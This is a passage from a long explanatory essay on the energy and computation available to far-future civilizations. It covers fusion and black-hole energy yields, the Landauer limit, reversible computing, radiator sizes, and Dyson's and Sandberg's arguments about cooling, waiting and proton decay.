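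Stars and gas also contain heavy elements, but extracting them would be a huge job. Sandberg and colleagues, for example, consider wrapping a galaxy in a graphene balloon to stop its gas from escaping. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns. Carbon makes up only 0.46% of the material available, so a civilization would have to mine about 400 million solar masses of stars or gas to get enough. They conclude that the balloon would probably not be worth building, since the gas it saved would weigh only about ten times as much as the balloon.

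They seem to be equally cautious in estimating how much data a supercluster could store. They allow only 10⁴³ kg for a supercluster of 50 Mpc radius, far less than its total mass. That figure matches the solid matter in their inventory after scaling to the smaller, denser region they use elsewhere.

A shortage of heavy elements would ease with time, because fusion makes them. Sandberg and colleagues cite a forecast that, after about a trillion years, stars will have changed the mix of elements to 20% hydrogen, 60% helium and 20% heavier elements. A civilization with its own fusion reactors could make heavy elements for building material faster, and would get energy from the same process.

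A civilization would eventually have to choose between using matter for energy and using it for building, because the most productive energy sources destroy atoms. Matter that falls into a black hole can still yield energy but can't be used for building. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the mass that goes into forming stars already ends up in black holes. They suggest that a civilization short of building material could prevent much of this by seeding gas clouds with dust so that they break up into smaller stars. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, this would take about a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust a year.

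### Ways to release energy

Einstein's E = mc² puts the energy in a kilogram of anything at 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If a process releases a fraction η of that, a mass m yields

$$E = \eta\,m\,c^2$$

Gurses tabulates η for the main processes:

| Process | Fraction released (η) | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.092% | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
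| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 0.38% | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.71% | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Accretion onto a black hole without spin | 5.7% | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Spin of a black hole, at most | 29% | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Accretion onto a fast-spinning black hole | 32% | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Evaporation of a black hole | 100% | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Annihilation of matter and antimatter | 100% | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ |

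Burning rearranges the electrons that hold molecules together but does not change the nuclei, so it releases very little energy. If the Sun were a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen burning at its present brightness, it would last about 2,700 years.

Fission splits a heavy nucleus into lighter ones with slightly less total mass. It is the easiest nuclear reaction to control, but its fuels, uranium and thorium, are among the rarest elements in the universe. They could power the first spacecraft but would add almost nothing to a supercluster's energy supply.

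**Fusion.** Four hydrogen nuclei weigh 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they form, and the difference comes out as energy. Hydrogen is by far the most common fuel, but its nuclei repel one another and fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Even in the Sun's core, at about 15 million degrees, the first step is so slow that the Sun as a whole produces only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, thousands of times less than a resting human body. Reactor designers on Earth prefer deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily. But deuterium is scarce and tritium decays within years, so a civilization that wanted to burn most of its hydrogen quickly would need reactors unlike any engineers are now building.

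**Accretion.** Gas falling toward a black hole usually settles into a spinning disc. Friction heats the disc, and the gas radiates away energy as it spirals inward. This continues down to the innermost stable orbit, after which the gas plunges in and takes the rest of its energy with it. For a black hole without spin, general relativity gives the fraction released by that point as

$$\eta = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{9}} \approx 0.057$$

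Gas that orbits a spinning black hole in the direction of its spin can get closer before falling in, so it releases more energy. The yield reaches 32% at the highest spin that accretion can produce. A civilization would have to bring its fuel to a black hole and collect the energy, much of it as X-rays, from an intensely hot disc. The outgoing radiation also pushes incoming gas away, which limits how fast the hole can be fed. At that limit, a black hole takes tens of millions of years or more to double in mass.

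A spinning black hole drags the space around it, and objects or magnetic fields in that region can carry off some of its rotational energy. At maximum spin, the rotational energy is 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, of the hole's mass-energy. If every black hole in case A were spinning at the maximum, their rotational energy would total about 2 × 10⁶⁰ joules, more than ten times what all the stars would radiate. Real black holes vary in spin, so the true figure is lower. Once a hole stops spinning, a civilization has to feed it more matter to make it spin again.

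Some simulations seem to yield more than 100% of the rest energy of the gas falling into a black hole. In one that Gurses cites, a spinning hole returned about 140%. The excess came from the hole's spin, and the yield drops below 100% if the mass the hole lost also counts as fuel.

**Evaporation.** According to Stephen Hawking's theory, a black hole glows faintly and loses mass as it does. Its temperature is

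$$T = \frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G M k}$$

where M is the hole's mass, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. A heavier hole is therefore colder. One with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, would emit about 10⁻²⁸ watts and would take about 10⁶⁷ years to disappear. The lifetime grows with the cube of the mass, so a hole ten times as heavy would last a thousand times longer.

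At present, such a hole would not shrink, because the night sky, at 2.7 K, is much warmer than the hole, which therefore absorbs more energy than it emits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a hole of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the sky for another 520 billion years. Small black holes are hot enough to be useful, but nobody knows how to make or feed one. A hole that would take the present age of the universe to evaporate would weigh about 500 million tonnes and be about as wide as a proton. By Gurses's figures, a one-kilogram hole would evaporate explosively in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

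**Annihilation.** When a particle meets its antiparticle, their whole mass turns into energy. But the universe contains almost no natural antimatter, and making it takes at least as much energy as it gives back. A civilization could still use antimatter to store energy for a spacecraft. Gurses also notes that when protons and antiprotons annihilate, about half of the energy goes to neutrinos, which pass through almost anything.

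Of these processes, only fusion and accretion have both a known mechanism and abundant fuel. Turning matter completely into energy is physically possible, but for now it provides an upper limit on the estimate rather than a forecast.

### Starlight and Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm collects light from a star, so it doesn't require building a fusion reactor. At one kilogram per square metre, collectors surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance would weigh about 2.8 × 10²³ kg, slightly less than Mercury. The solid matter in case A could supply thousands of such swarms for every star the size of the Sun, so building material would not be a constraint.

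The main weakness of a swarm is that it can't control how much fuel the star burns or when. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the lifetime output by assuming that a star like the Sun shines at the Sun's present brightness for 10 billion years. It radiates about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules, equivalent to 0.068% of its mass. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen completely would yield about ten times as much energy as the star radiates per kilogram of its mass, because most of the star's hydrogen never reaches the core, where fusion takes place.

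The estimate applies that fraction to stars of every size, which probably makes the total too low. The smallest stars mix their gas thoroughly and burn nearly all their hydrogen over trillions of years. Per kilogram, they could eventually radiate about seven times as much energy as the Sun. A swarm around one of them would capture most of the energy fusion can provide, but very slowly.

Whether existing stars are wasteful therefore depends on how a civilization can extract energy from matter. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that starlight is only a minor loss if mass can be converted fully into energy, since a star loses less than a thousandth of its mass by shining. If a civilization is limited to fusion, a Sun-like star would use up about a tenth of its potential fusion energy over its life, and a small red star nearly all of it. That civilization would have good reason to collect the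 light, or to remove gas from stars and store it for later.

### Totals for both cases

Multiplying each mass by the fraction a process releases gives the totals. For starlight in case A, the sum is

$$2.74\times10^{45}\ \text{kg} \times 0.000679 \times c^2 = 1.7\times10^{59}\ \text{J}$$

| Method | Case A (joules) | Case B (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting starlight | 1.7 × 10⁵⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁵⁵ |
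| Fusing all ordinary matter | 3.2 × 10⁶¹ | 4.6 × 10⁵⁶ |
| Dropping it into black holes | 2.6 × 10⁶² to 1.4 × 10⁶³ | 3.7 × 10⁵⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Converting it completely | 4.5 × 10⁶³ | 6.5 × 10⁵⁸ |

Even the smallest of these totals, the starlight of the Local Group, would supply humanity at its 2025 rate of energy use for about 3 × 10³⁴ years. The rows are alternatives, so adding them would count the same matter more than once. A civilization could still fuse its hydrogen and then drop the fusion products into a black hole, which would yield slightly more energy than accretion alone.

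The fusion row uses hydrogen's 0.71% yield for all the matter, although only about three-quarters of it is hydrogen. Fusing only the hydrogen into helium would yield about 2.4 × 10⁶¹ joules in case A. Continuing to iron, where fusion stops releasing energy, would bring the total back to 3.2 × 10⁶¹ joules.

Uncertainty about the thin gas matters more. If a civilization could use only stars and the gas inside galaxies, fusion would yield about 2.3 × 10⁶⁰ joules in case A, one fourteenth of the figure in the table, and 2.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules in case B, half the figure in the table. Uncertainty about the Local Group's mass has less effect than its range suggests, because most of that mass is dark matter and astronomers count the stars separately.

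The most tempting mistake is to count dark matter as usable energy. Multiplying the whole mass of each region by c² gives 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ joules for case A and 5.9 × 10⁵⁹ for case B, about seven and nine times the correct ceilings. Dark matter has mass, so in principle it contains that much energy, but nobody knows how to release it. It does not respond noticeably to light or magnetic fields, so no known container could hold it. It also lacks the friction that makes gas form a hot disc around a black hole. Sandberg and colleagues allow that it might serve as fuel if its particles can annihilate one another. Physicists have not yet identified those particles, so any estimate that includes this energy should list it separately.

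Another mistake is to compare a total in joules with a power in watts. At the 10³⁶ watts of a Type III civilization, the fusion energy in case B would last about 15 trillion years. The same supply would last a Type II civilization ten billion times as long. In case A, starlight spread over 10 billion years comes to about 5 × 10⁴¹ watts, which gives K = 3.6. Settlements able to convert matter completely into energy could use it at the same rate, and so have the same K, for about 270 trillion years.

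## How much computation a joule buys

The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, follows from the second law in a few lines. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, give a short derivation. Take N memory cells, each equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Together they have 2ᴺ possible arrangements, so their entropy is N k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting every cell to 0 leaves a single arrangement, which has no entropy. The total cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

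$$Q \geq N k T \ln 2$$

The machine has to supply that heat by doing work, so the limit sets a minimum energy cost.

| Temperature at which the heat leaves | Least energy per erasure | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.725 K (today's night sky) | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.8 × 10²² |

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves the machine. Refrigerating a chip doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as erasing at the lower temperature saves. Gurses cites an experiment in which physicists erased a bit by forcing a microscopic bead into one of two wells. The heat released came closer to that minimum as they slowed the operation down.

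### Where present hardware stands

A logic gate in a fast modern chip uses about 0.65 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ J) each time it switches. Gurses takes this figure from the chip industry's 2023 roadmap. It is about 230,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K. Other published figures range from about 11,000 to a million times the limit. The roadmap projects that the energy per switch will fall only by about half, to 0.33 femtojoules, by 2033.

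Progress was much faster in the past. Switching a vacuum tube took about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ J in 1950, so the energy per switch has since fallen by a factor of 500 billion. Living cells are much closer to the limit. A ribosome, which builds proteins from genetic instructions, uses about 32 times as much energy as the limit for each bit it specifies.

Most of the energy a chip wastes is lost when its gates switch. Each gate stores a bit as electric charge, and switching turns the energy in that charge into heat. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, compares this to stopping a vehicle with its brakes instead of storing its energy in a flywheel.

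A floating-point operation, the usual unit for rating supercomputers, is a much larger unit of computation than a switching event. El Capitan, which led the world rankings through 2025, drew 29.7 megawatts while performing 1.81 × 10¹⁸ of these operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Each operation used 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ J, as much energy as 25,000 switching events, although some of that went to memory and communication. At the 300 K limit, the same energy would erase 5.7 billion bits.

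A logic step also differs from an erasure, since a step might erase one bit, part of a bit or nothing. An estimate of 10⁴² operations per second therefore means little without a definition of "operation".

### Computing without erasing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that the unavoidable heat comes from discarding information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) illustrates this with addition. If a computer replaces 2 and 2 with 4, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 1 and 3 also add up to 4. If it kept one of the original numbers with the sum, it could recover the other by subtraction. A computation is reversible if every step keeps enough information to undo it, and such steps have no minimum energy requirement.

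Landauer considered a computer that never discards anything, but its memory would soon fill with old records. Erasing them would release the heat it had avoided. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the records without erasing them:

1. Run the calculation forward and record whatever an ordinary computer would discard at each step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
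3. Run the calculation backward, using the records to undo each step and clearing each record along the way.

At the end, the computer holds the original input and the answer, and the rest of its memory is blank again. This works because the program and the input determine every record, so the computer can undo the records in reverse order. It must copy the answer before running backward, because doing so also undoes the original answer.

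The method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation, plus temporary storage for one record per step. Bennett reduces the storage by dividing a job into segments and clearing the records after each one. A job of n steps that uses s cells of working memory then needs about

$$2\sqrt{ns}$$

cells of temporary storage. For a trillion steps and a million cells, that is two billion cells instead of a trillion. In exchange, the computer performs every step twice forward and twice backward.

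### Errors, fresh memory and speed

Real machines make mistakes, even when running reversible programs. Bennett describes a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which hard balls bounce off one another and off fixed walls. A ball represents a 1, and its absence represents a 0. With perfect balls and walls, this computer would run at full speed and lose no energy. But each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths, so an error of one part in 10¹⁵ would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions. Even turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would shift gravity enough to scramble the paths within a few hundred collisions.

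Bennett's more realistic alternative makes use of random motion. Heat jostles the parts of the machine, which fit together so that they can move only one step forward or one step back along the intended calculation. A small driving energy ε per step tips the balance:

$$\frac{\text{forward steps}}{\text{backward steps}} = e^{\varepsilon/kT}$$

At a driving energy ε of 0.1 kT, well below the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, the computer takes about 11 steps forward for every 10 back, so most of its steps cancel out. When the driving energy is small, halving it also halves the net speed, so the energy used per step reaches zero only when the computer stops making progress.

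An ordinary computer cannot drift like this. If each step discards one bit, each state could have come from two earlier states, and a machine moving backward would enter states it had never been in. Preventing that takes about kT ln 2 of energy per step, the Landauer limit.

Running slowly also gives errors more time to build up. In one of Bennett's examples, a copying machine makes an error in one of every 10,000 forward or backward movements. It gets about one copied symbol in 1,000 wrong when driven at 0.1 kT per step, but produces almost nothing but errors when driven at a thousandth of that energy.

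Correcting an error always uses negentropy. The machine can move the error into a spare memory cell, but it must reset that cell before using it again. The logic in today's quantum computers is reversible, but their error correction depends on constant resets. Gurses estimates that Google's Willow processor uses about 6 × 10⁻⁴ J per reset, mostly to run the equipment around the chip.

Sandberg and colleagues note that new memory also takes energy, at least N kT ln 2 to prepare N blank cells, in addition to the work of building them. Each answer a civilization wants to keep uses some of those cells permanently.

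These costs can still be small relative to the computing they support. If one step in a trillion went wrong and each repair took 100 erasures, there would be an average of one erasure for every ten billion steps. A civilization with reversible computers could then use very little energy per step, but it would need more hardware to make up for the slower speed. When heat per step is proportional to speed, 1,000 machines running at a thousandth of full speed would do the work of one fast machine with a thousandth of the energy. Such a civilization could run short of matter, memory and time before it ran short of energy.

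### Reversible chips so far

Engineers have built reversible chips, but the energy savings are still modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. The chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually so that energy can flow back to an on-chip power supply. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives its energy-recovery factor as 1.41 for an adding circuit. If that factor is the ratio of a regular circuit's energy use to the chip's, the saving is 29%, close to the Science News figure.

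The design in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) would recycle about 29/30 of its energy in each clock cycle. That figure appears to come from a simulation, so it isn't directly comparable with a measurement from a working chip.

*RENESIS* (2026) presents software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones. It also explains why partial reversibility isn't enough. When a gate in one of these circuits erases a bit, it loses the full energy of its electric charge, which is far above the Landauer limit. The charge can return to the supply only if the circuit has undone the computation. Avoiding this loss takes extra wiring, memory and steps, so the software checks whether the energy saved is worth the overhead.

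Superconducting circuits come closer to the Landauer limit. Gurses cites one that uses 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J per switching element at 4.2 K, about 35 times the limit at that temperature. Refrigeration raises the energy use of such circuits to between 35 and 35,000 times the limit at 300 K. None of these designs has shown that a large computer can operate below the limit, as a reversible civilization's computers would need to do on an enormous scale.

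### A separate limit on speed

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast any machine can compute, including a reversible one. A system holding energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The maximum number of steps per second is therefore

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

A machine holding one joule of energy could perform up to 6 × 10³³ steps per second. It doesn't have to use the energy up, so the same joule could support computation for as long as the machine keeps running. At this limit, a gate holding 0.65 femtojoules could switch 4 × 10¹⁸ times per second, more than a billion times as often as a current 3-gigahertz chip does.

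In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would hold 9 × 10¹⁶ J and could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. It could store about 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd's computer would be impossible to use. He writes that to an outside observer it would appear to be at about a billion degrees, like a small piece of the Big Bang. No solid container could survive that temperature, and without one the hot radiation would escape in less than a billionth of a second. Even if the computer could shed its heat at 300 K and had to erase only one bit in every 10²⁰ steps, it would produce about 16 gigawatts of heat, the output of more than a dozen large nuclear reactors.

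*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the maximum speed is lower still, because gravity limits the accuracy of clocks. Its bound is a thousand times lower than Lloyd's if the computer does many steps in parallel, and a billion times lower if it does them one at a time. Heat would limit a practical machine long before it reached either bound.

### Getting rid of the heat

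In space, a spherical computer of radius R and surface temperature T radiates away a net power of

$$P = 4\pi R^2 \sigma\,(T^4 - T_0^4)$$

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T₀ is the temperature of the sky, now 2.725 K. When the radiator is much warmer than the sky, its temperature rises as the fourth root of power per unit area. Using 10,000 times as much power through the same radiator makes it ten times hotter, which makes each erasure ten times as expensive. The computer then erases 1,000 times as many bits per second but gets only a tenth as many from each joule.

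Cold computing therefore requires enormous radiators. Gurses finds that a sphere at 300 K would need a radius of 1.3 × 10¹¹ m, slightly less than Earth's distance from the Sun, to radiate 10²⁶ W, about a quarter of the Sun's output. At 3 K, the radius would be 2.3 × 10¹⁵ m, about a quarter of a light-year. At one kilogram per square metre, the 300 K radiator would weigh less than Mercury, and the 3 K radiator would weigh as much as 33 Suns. A radiator must stay warmer than the sky, because at the sky's temperature it would shed no net heat.

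### A computer powered by a star

Robert Bradbury proposed surrounding a star with computers, a design called a Matrioshka brain. He estimated that it could perform 10⁴² operations per second with 10²⁶ W. At the Landauer limit, the same power would allow 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ erasures per second at 300 K, about 35,000 times as many. Bradbury's figure is lower because he assumed a mechanical nanocomputer design that would use 10⁻¹⁶ J per operation. Because operations and erasures are different quantities, the ratio does not show how much useful computing a better design could add.

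| How the 10²⁶ W is used | What is counted | Number per second |
|---|---|---|
| At El Capitan's efficiency | 64-bit floating-point operations | 6 × 10³⁶ |
| With 2023 logic gates | Switching events | 1.5 × 10⁴¹ |
| Bradbury's design | Processor operations | 10⁴² |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | Bit erasures | 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Landauer limit at 2.725 K | Bit erasures | 3.8 × 10⁴⁸ |

Reversible logic steps have no row because power alone does not limit how many a computer can perform. The limits are the number of machines, their speed and their error rate.

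### Signal delay

The parts of a computer also have to exchange information, which can't travel faster than light. A light-speed signal would take about 14 minutes to cross the 300 K radiator around Bradbury's star, about six months to cross the 3 K version, and 2.5 million years to travel between the Milky Way and Andromeda.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that light needs about 326 million years to cross a supercluster 100 Mpc wide. Case A is twice as wide, so a signal would take about 650 million years to cross it, even before allowing for the expansion of space. Only about 21 such crossings would fit into the time since the Big Bang.

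A mind that needed to send signals from one side to the other ten times per second could be no more than 30,000 km wide, a little over twice Earth's diameter. A slower mind could be larger, but one that filled case A would take longer to form a single thought than animals have existed on Earth. A civilization on that scale would therefore consist of many minds. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the delay matters little if the civilization can pursue its goals, such as creating happy lives, locally. It would matter a great deal for a calculation in which each step depended on results from the whole region.

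### Totals for both cases

Fusing all the ordinary matter in case A would release 3.2 × 10⁶¹ J. At 300 K, that would pay for

$$\frac{3.2\times10^{61}\ \text{J}}{2.87\times10^{-21}\ \text{J per erasure}} = 1.1\times10^{82}\ \text{erasures}$$

At today's sky temperature, the maximum would be about 10⁸⁴. The other energy sources give the following limits:

| Energy source | Case A, 300 K | Case A, 2.7 K | Case B, 300 K | Case B, 2.7 K |
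|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting starlight | 6 × 10⁷⁹ | 7 × 10⁸¹ | 7 × 10⁷⁵ | 8 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Fusing all ordinary matter | 1 × 10⁸² | 1 × 10⁸⁴ | 2 × 10⁷⁷ | 2 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Dropping it into black holes, at most | 5 × 10⁸³ | 5 × 10⁸⁵ | 7 × 10⁷⁸ | 8 × 10⁸⁰ |
| Converting it completely | 2 × 10⁸⁴ | 2 × 10⁸⁶ | 2 × 10⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁸¹ |

The fusion energy in case A would power only about 5 × 10⁷⁶ switching events in the logic gates of 2023. Better hardware could increase this total more than colder surroundings could. Reaching the Landauer limit at 300 K would multiply it by about 230,000, while cooling from 300 K to the temperature of the sky would multiply it by only 110.

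The totals at 2.7 K are also far harder to reach. If a civilization turned all the solid matter in case A into radiators weighing one kilogram per square metre, the rate at which the radiators shed heat would determine how long it took to use the fusion energy.

| Radiator temperature | Total erasures | Time to use the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.1 × 10⁸² | 560 million years |
| 30 K | 1.1 × 10⁸³ | 5.6 trillion years |
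| 3 K | 1.1 × 10⁸⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ years |

Cooling the radiators from 300 K to 30 K gives ten times as many erasures but takes 10,000 times as long. Cooling from 30 K to 3 K gives another factor of ten but takes more than 30,000 times as long, because a radiator at 3 K absorbs about two-thirds as much heat from the sky as it emits. The times in the table are for a sky as warm as today's, although the sky would be far colder long before the energy in the last two rows ran out. Thinner radiators, or heavy elements made in fusion reactors, would shorten these times.

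A civilization that wanted to keep everything it learned would run out of storage while nearly all of its energy remained. Sandberg and colleagues put the storage limit for 10⁴³ kg of matter at about 10⁶⁹ bits, or roughly one bit per atom. At one bit per carbon atom, the solid matter in case A could store about 2 × 10⁶⁸ bits, and the fusion energy would be enough to erase and reuse each bit more than 50 trillion times at 300 K. In case B, the energy would be enough to reuse each bit about six trillion times.

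## Whether waiting helps, and the total the future allows

At today's sky temperature, the fusion energy in case A would be enough for about 10⁸⁴ bit erasures. But the sky is still cooling, and erasing a bit takes less energy when the heat goes into colder surroundings. A civilization that waited might therefore get far more computation from the same supply. How much more depends on how cold the universe becomes and how long matter lasts. Physicists disagree about whether computing early wastes anything.

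### Life that keeps slowing down

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life could survive forever in an expanding universe. He wrote two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, so the sky in his calculation cools without limit. He also assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on any particular material, so it could move into bodies suited to the cold.

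Dyson supposed that a copy of a living thing, built to run at a lower temperature, would have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature it would think at half the speed, and each thought would take half the energy, so its power use would fall to a quarter:

$$m = k f Q\,\theta^2$$

Here m is the power, θ is the temperature and f is a constant that converts temperature into speed of thought. Q is the entropy, in bits, that the creature produces in each moment of experience. For a person who gives off 200 watts at 300 K and whose moments last about a second, Q is roughly 10²³.

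Slowing down alone cannot keep a society of a given size from eventually exhausting any finite store of energy. The power a cold body can radiate falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only as the square. Below some temperature, it can no longer get rid of its own heat. The society therefore has a minimum temperature and a minimum power at which it can run.

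Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society would sleep for a growing share of the time while its radiators went on shedding heat. In his example, both the temperature and the share of time spent awake fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking then falls as t^(−3/4) and the average power as t^(−9/8). Adding up each from the present time t₀ onward gives

$$\int_{t_0}^{\infty} t^{-3/4}\,dt = \infty \qquad \int_{t_0}^{\infty} t^{-9/8}\,dt = 8\,t_0^{-1/8}$$

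A finite amount of energy could support an unlimited amount of thinking. A society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ J to live forever. Dyson compares this to eight hours of the Sun's output, though the Sun now emits that much in less than five.

Memory was a harder problem, because a fixed number of atoms can hold only a fixed number of digital bits. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one had to erase the memory of one's origins to make room for new experience. He suggested analogue records, such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure more finely as the stars moved apart. The capacity of such a memory would grow with the logarithm of time.

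### The final temperature

Constant dark energy rules out endless cooling. It surrounds every observer with an event horizon, and theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint heat, much as a black hole does. The de Sitter temperature of that heat is

$$T_{dS} = \frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k}$$

where H is the expansion rate. Gurses uses the rate that the universe is approaching and gets 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Sandberg and colleagues get 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which corresponds to the present, faster rate.

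Krauss and Starkman show why this defeats Dyson's plan in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000). A radiator cannot stay colder than its surroundings, and refrigerating the mind takes more energy than the lower temperature saves. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. The society could not live on the horizon's heat either, because cooling a body enough to absorb that heat takes more energy than the society could then extract from it.

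They argue that hibernation would fail even without dark energy:

- A sleeping society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and it will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it.
- In a universe that cools forever, a body receives only a finite number of photons from the sky. After the last one arrives, it has lost thermal contact with its surroundings.
- A machine made of finitely many particles has finitely many states. To keep having new thoughts it must erase old ones, and each erasure releases heat.

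The loss of thermal contact is the least serious of these in our universe because, as Sandberg and colleagues note, the de Sitter radiation never fades. The limit on the number of states is the hardest to escape. Dyson's idea of storing memory in the angles between stars might have avoided it in the universe he assumed, but in ours, accelerating expansion eventually carries unbound stars beyond the horizon. Even so, Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy, though finite, could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

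### The argument for waiting

Sandberg and colleagues use the final temperature to decide when a civilization should start using its energy. If the sky cooled forever, the civilization would always gain by waiting a little longer, so it would never compute anything. A lowest temperature gives it a reason to stop waiting.

The sky's temperature halves each time cosmic expansion doubles distances. Cooling from 2.725 K to 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K takes about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years at Ord's long-run rate of one halving every 12 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues report 1.4 trillion years, although their formula gives about 1.0 trillion with the present expansion rate.

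At the end of the wait, a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By that estimate, the mass of Earth, converted to energy then, could power more erasures than the observable universe could now. Sandberg and colleagues call the strategy aestivation, the term for an animal's sleep through a hot season, and propose it as a reason astronomers see no aliens. Minds that paused during the wait would not experience it, so even a somewhat impatient civilization might choose to wait.

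The factor of 10³⁰ applies only to a machine that runs almost exactly at the final temperature, and any activity warms it. A sphere of radius r that uses power P settles at

$$T = \left[\frac{P}{4\pi\sigma r^2} + T_{dS}^4\right]^{1/4}$$

Sandberg and colleagues apply this to a supercluster of 50 Mpc radius. One watt spread over its surface would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, 10¹⁹ times the final temperature.

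They work out three rates of spending:

| Working temperature | Power (watts) | Time to use the energy (years) | Total erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 10³³ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁹³ |
| Near 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ | about 10¹³⁰ | 10¹¹⁵ |

The first total differs from the published one. A power of 5.7 × 10²¹ W for 10³³ years comes to 1.8 × 10⁶² J, and erasing one bit at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K takes 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ J:

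$$\frac{1.8\times10^{62}\ \text{J}}{7.3\times10^{-29}\ \text{J per erasure}} = 2.5\times10^{90}$$

Sandberg and colleagues print 10⁸⁰, which must be an error, because the same energy would allow about 7 × 10⁸⁴ erasures at today's sky temperature. If the printed figure were right, waiting would reduce the number of erasures by a factor of about 70,000.

They consider the second rate more realistic than the third. Above about 10⁻⁸ K, heat causes most errors in stored bits, so cooling helps. Below that temperature, most errors come from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to climb, and cooling does not prevent that. At the long-run rate of expansion, the sky will cool to 10⁻⁸ K in about 340 billion years.

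At the third rate, the civilization would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from each erasure. It may need even longer, because the formula for T does not hold when the waves are longer than the radiator. Radiation at 10⁻³⁰ K has a typical wavelength of about 3 × 10²⁷ m, some 2,000 times the radius of the supercluster. Krauss and Starkman had raised the same problem for Dyson's hibernating societies.

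### Proton decay as a deadline

The two slower rates are possible only if matter lasts long enough. Some theories of particle physics predict that protons eventually decay into lighter particles, which would destroy both the computers and their fuel. No experiment has seen this happen, and Dyson assumed for simplicity that it never does. Sandberg and colleagues use a proton lifetime of 10³³ years in one calculation and at least 10³⁴ years in another.

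Other changes come much sooner. Most of these times are Dyson's:

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The sky reaches its final temperature | 10¹² |
| The smallest stars burn out and cool | 10¹⁴ |
| Passing stars strip planets from their suns | 10¹⁵ |
| Most stars escape from their galaxies | 10¹⁹ |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | 10³⁴ or later |
| Solid matter flows like a liquid | 10⁶⁵ |

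The escape of stars matters for case B. Gravity will hold the Local Group together against cosmic expansion, but chance encounters between stars will still throw most of them out, one at a time. A civilization that meant to use its fuel over 10³³ years would have to collect it long before that period ended.

If there is a deadline, the best plan is to wait until the sky is cold enough and then spread the energy evenly over the remaining time. The total number of erasures grows only as the fourth root of that time, so a deadline ten times as far away adds less than 80%, and the uncertainty about the proton's lifetime makes little difference.

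The size of the radiators matters more. Covering the surface of Sandberg and colleagues' supercluster, even with graphene one atom thick, would take about 2 × 10⁴³ kg, twice the solid matter they assume it has. The table below is based on smaller radiators, made from the solid matter in each case at one kilogram per square metre, and on the energy from fusing all the ordinary matter.

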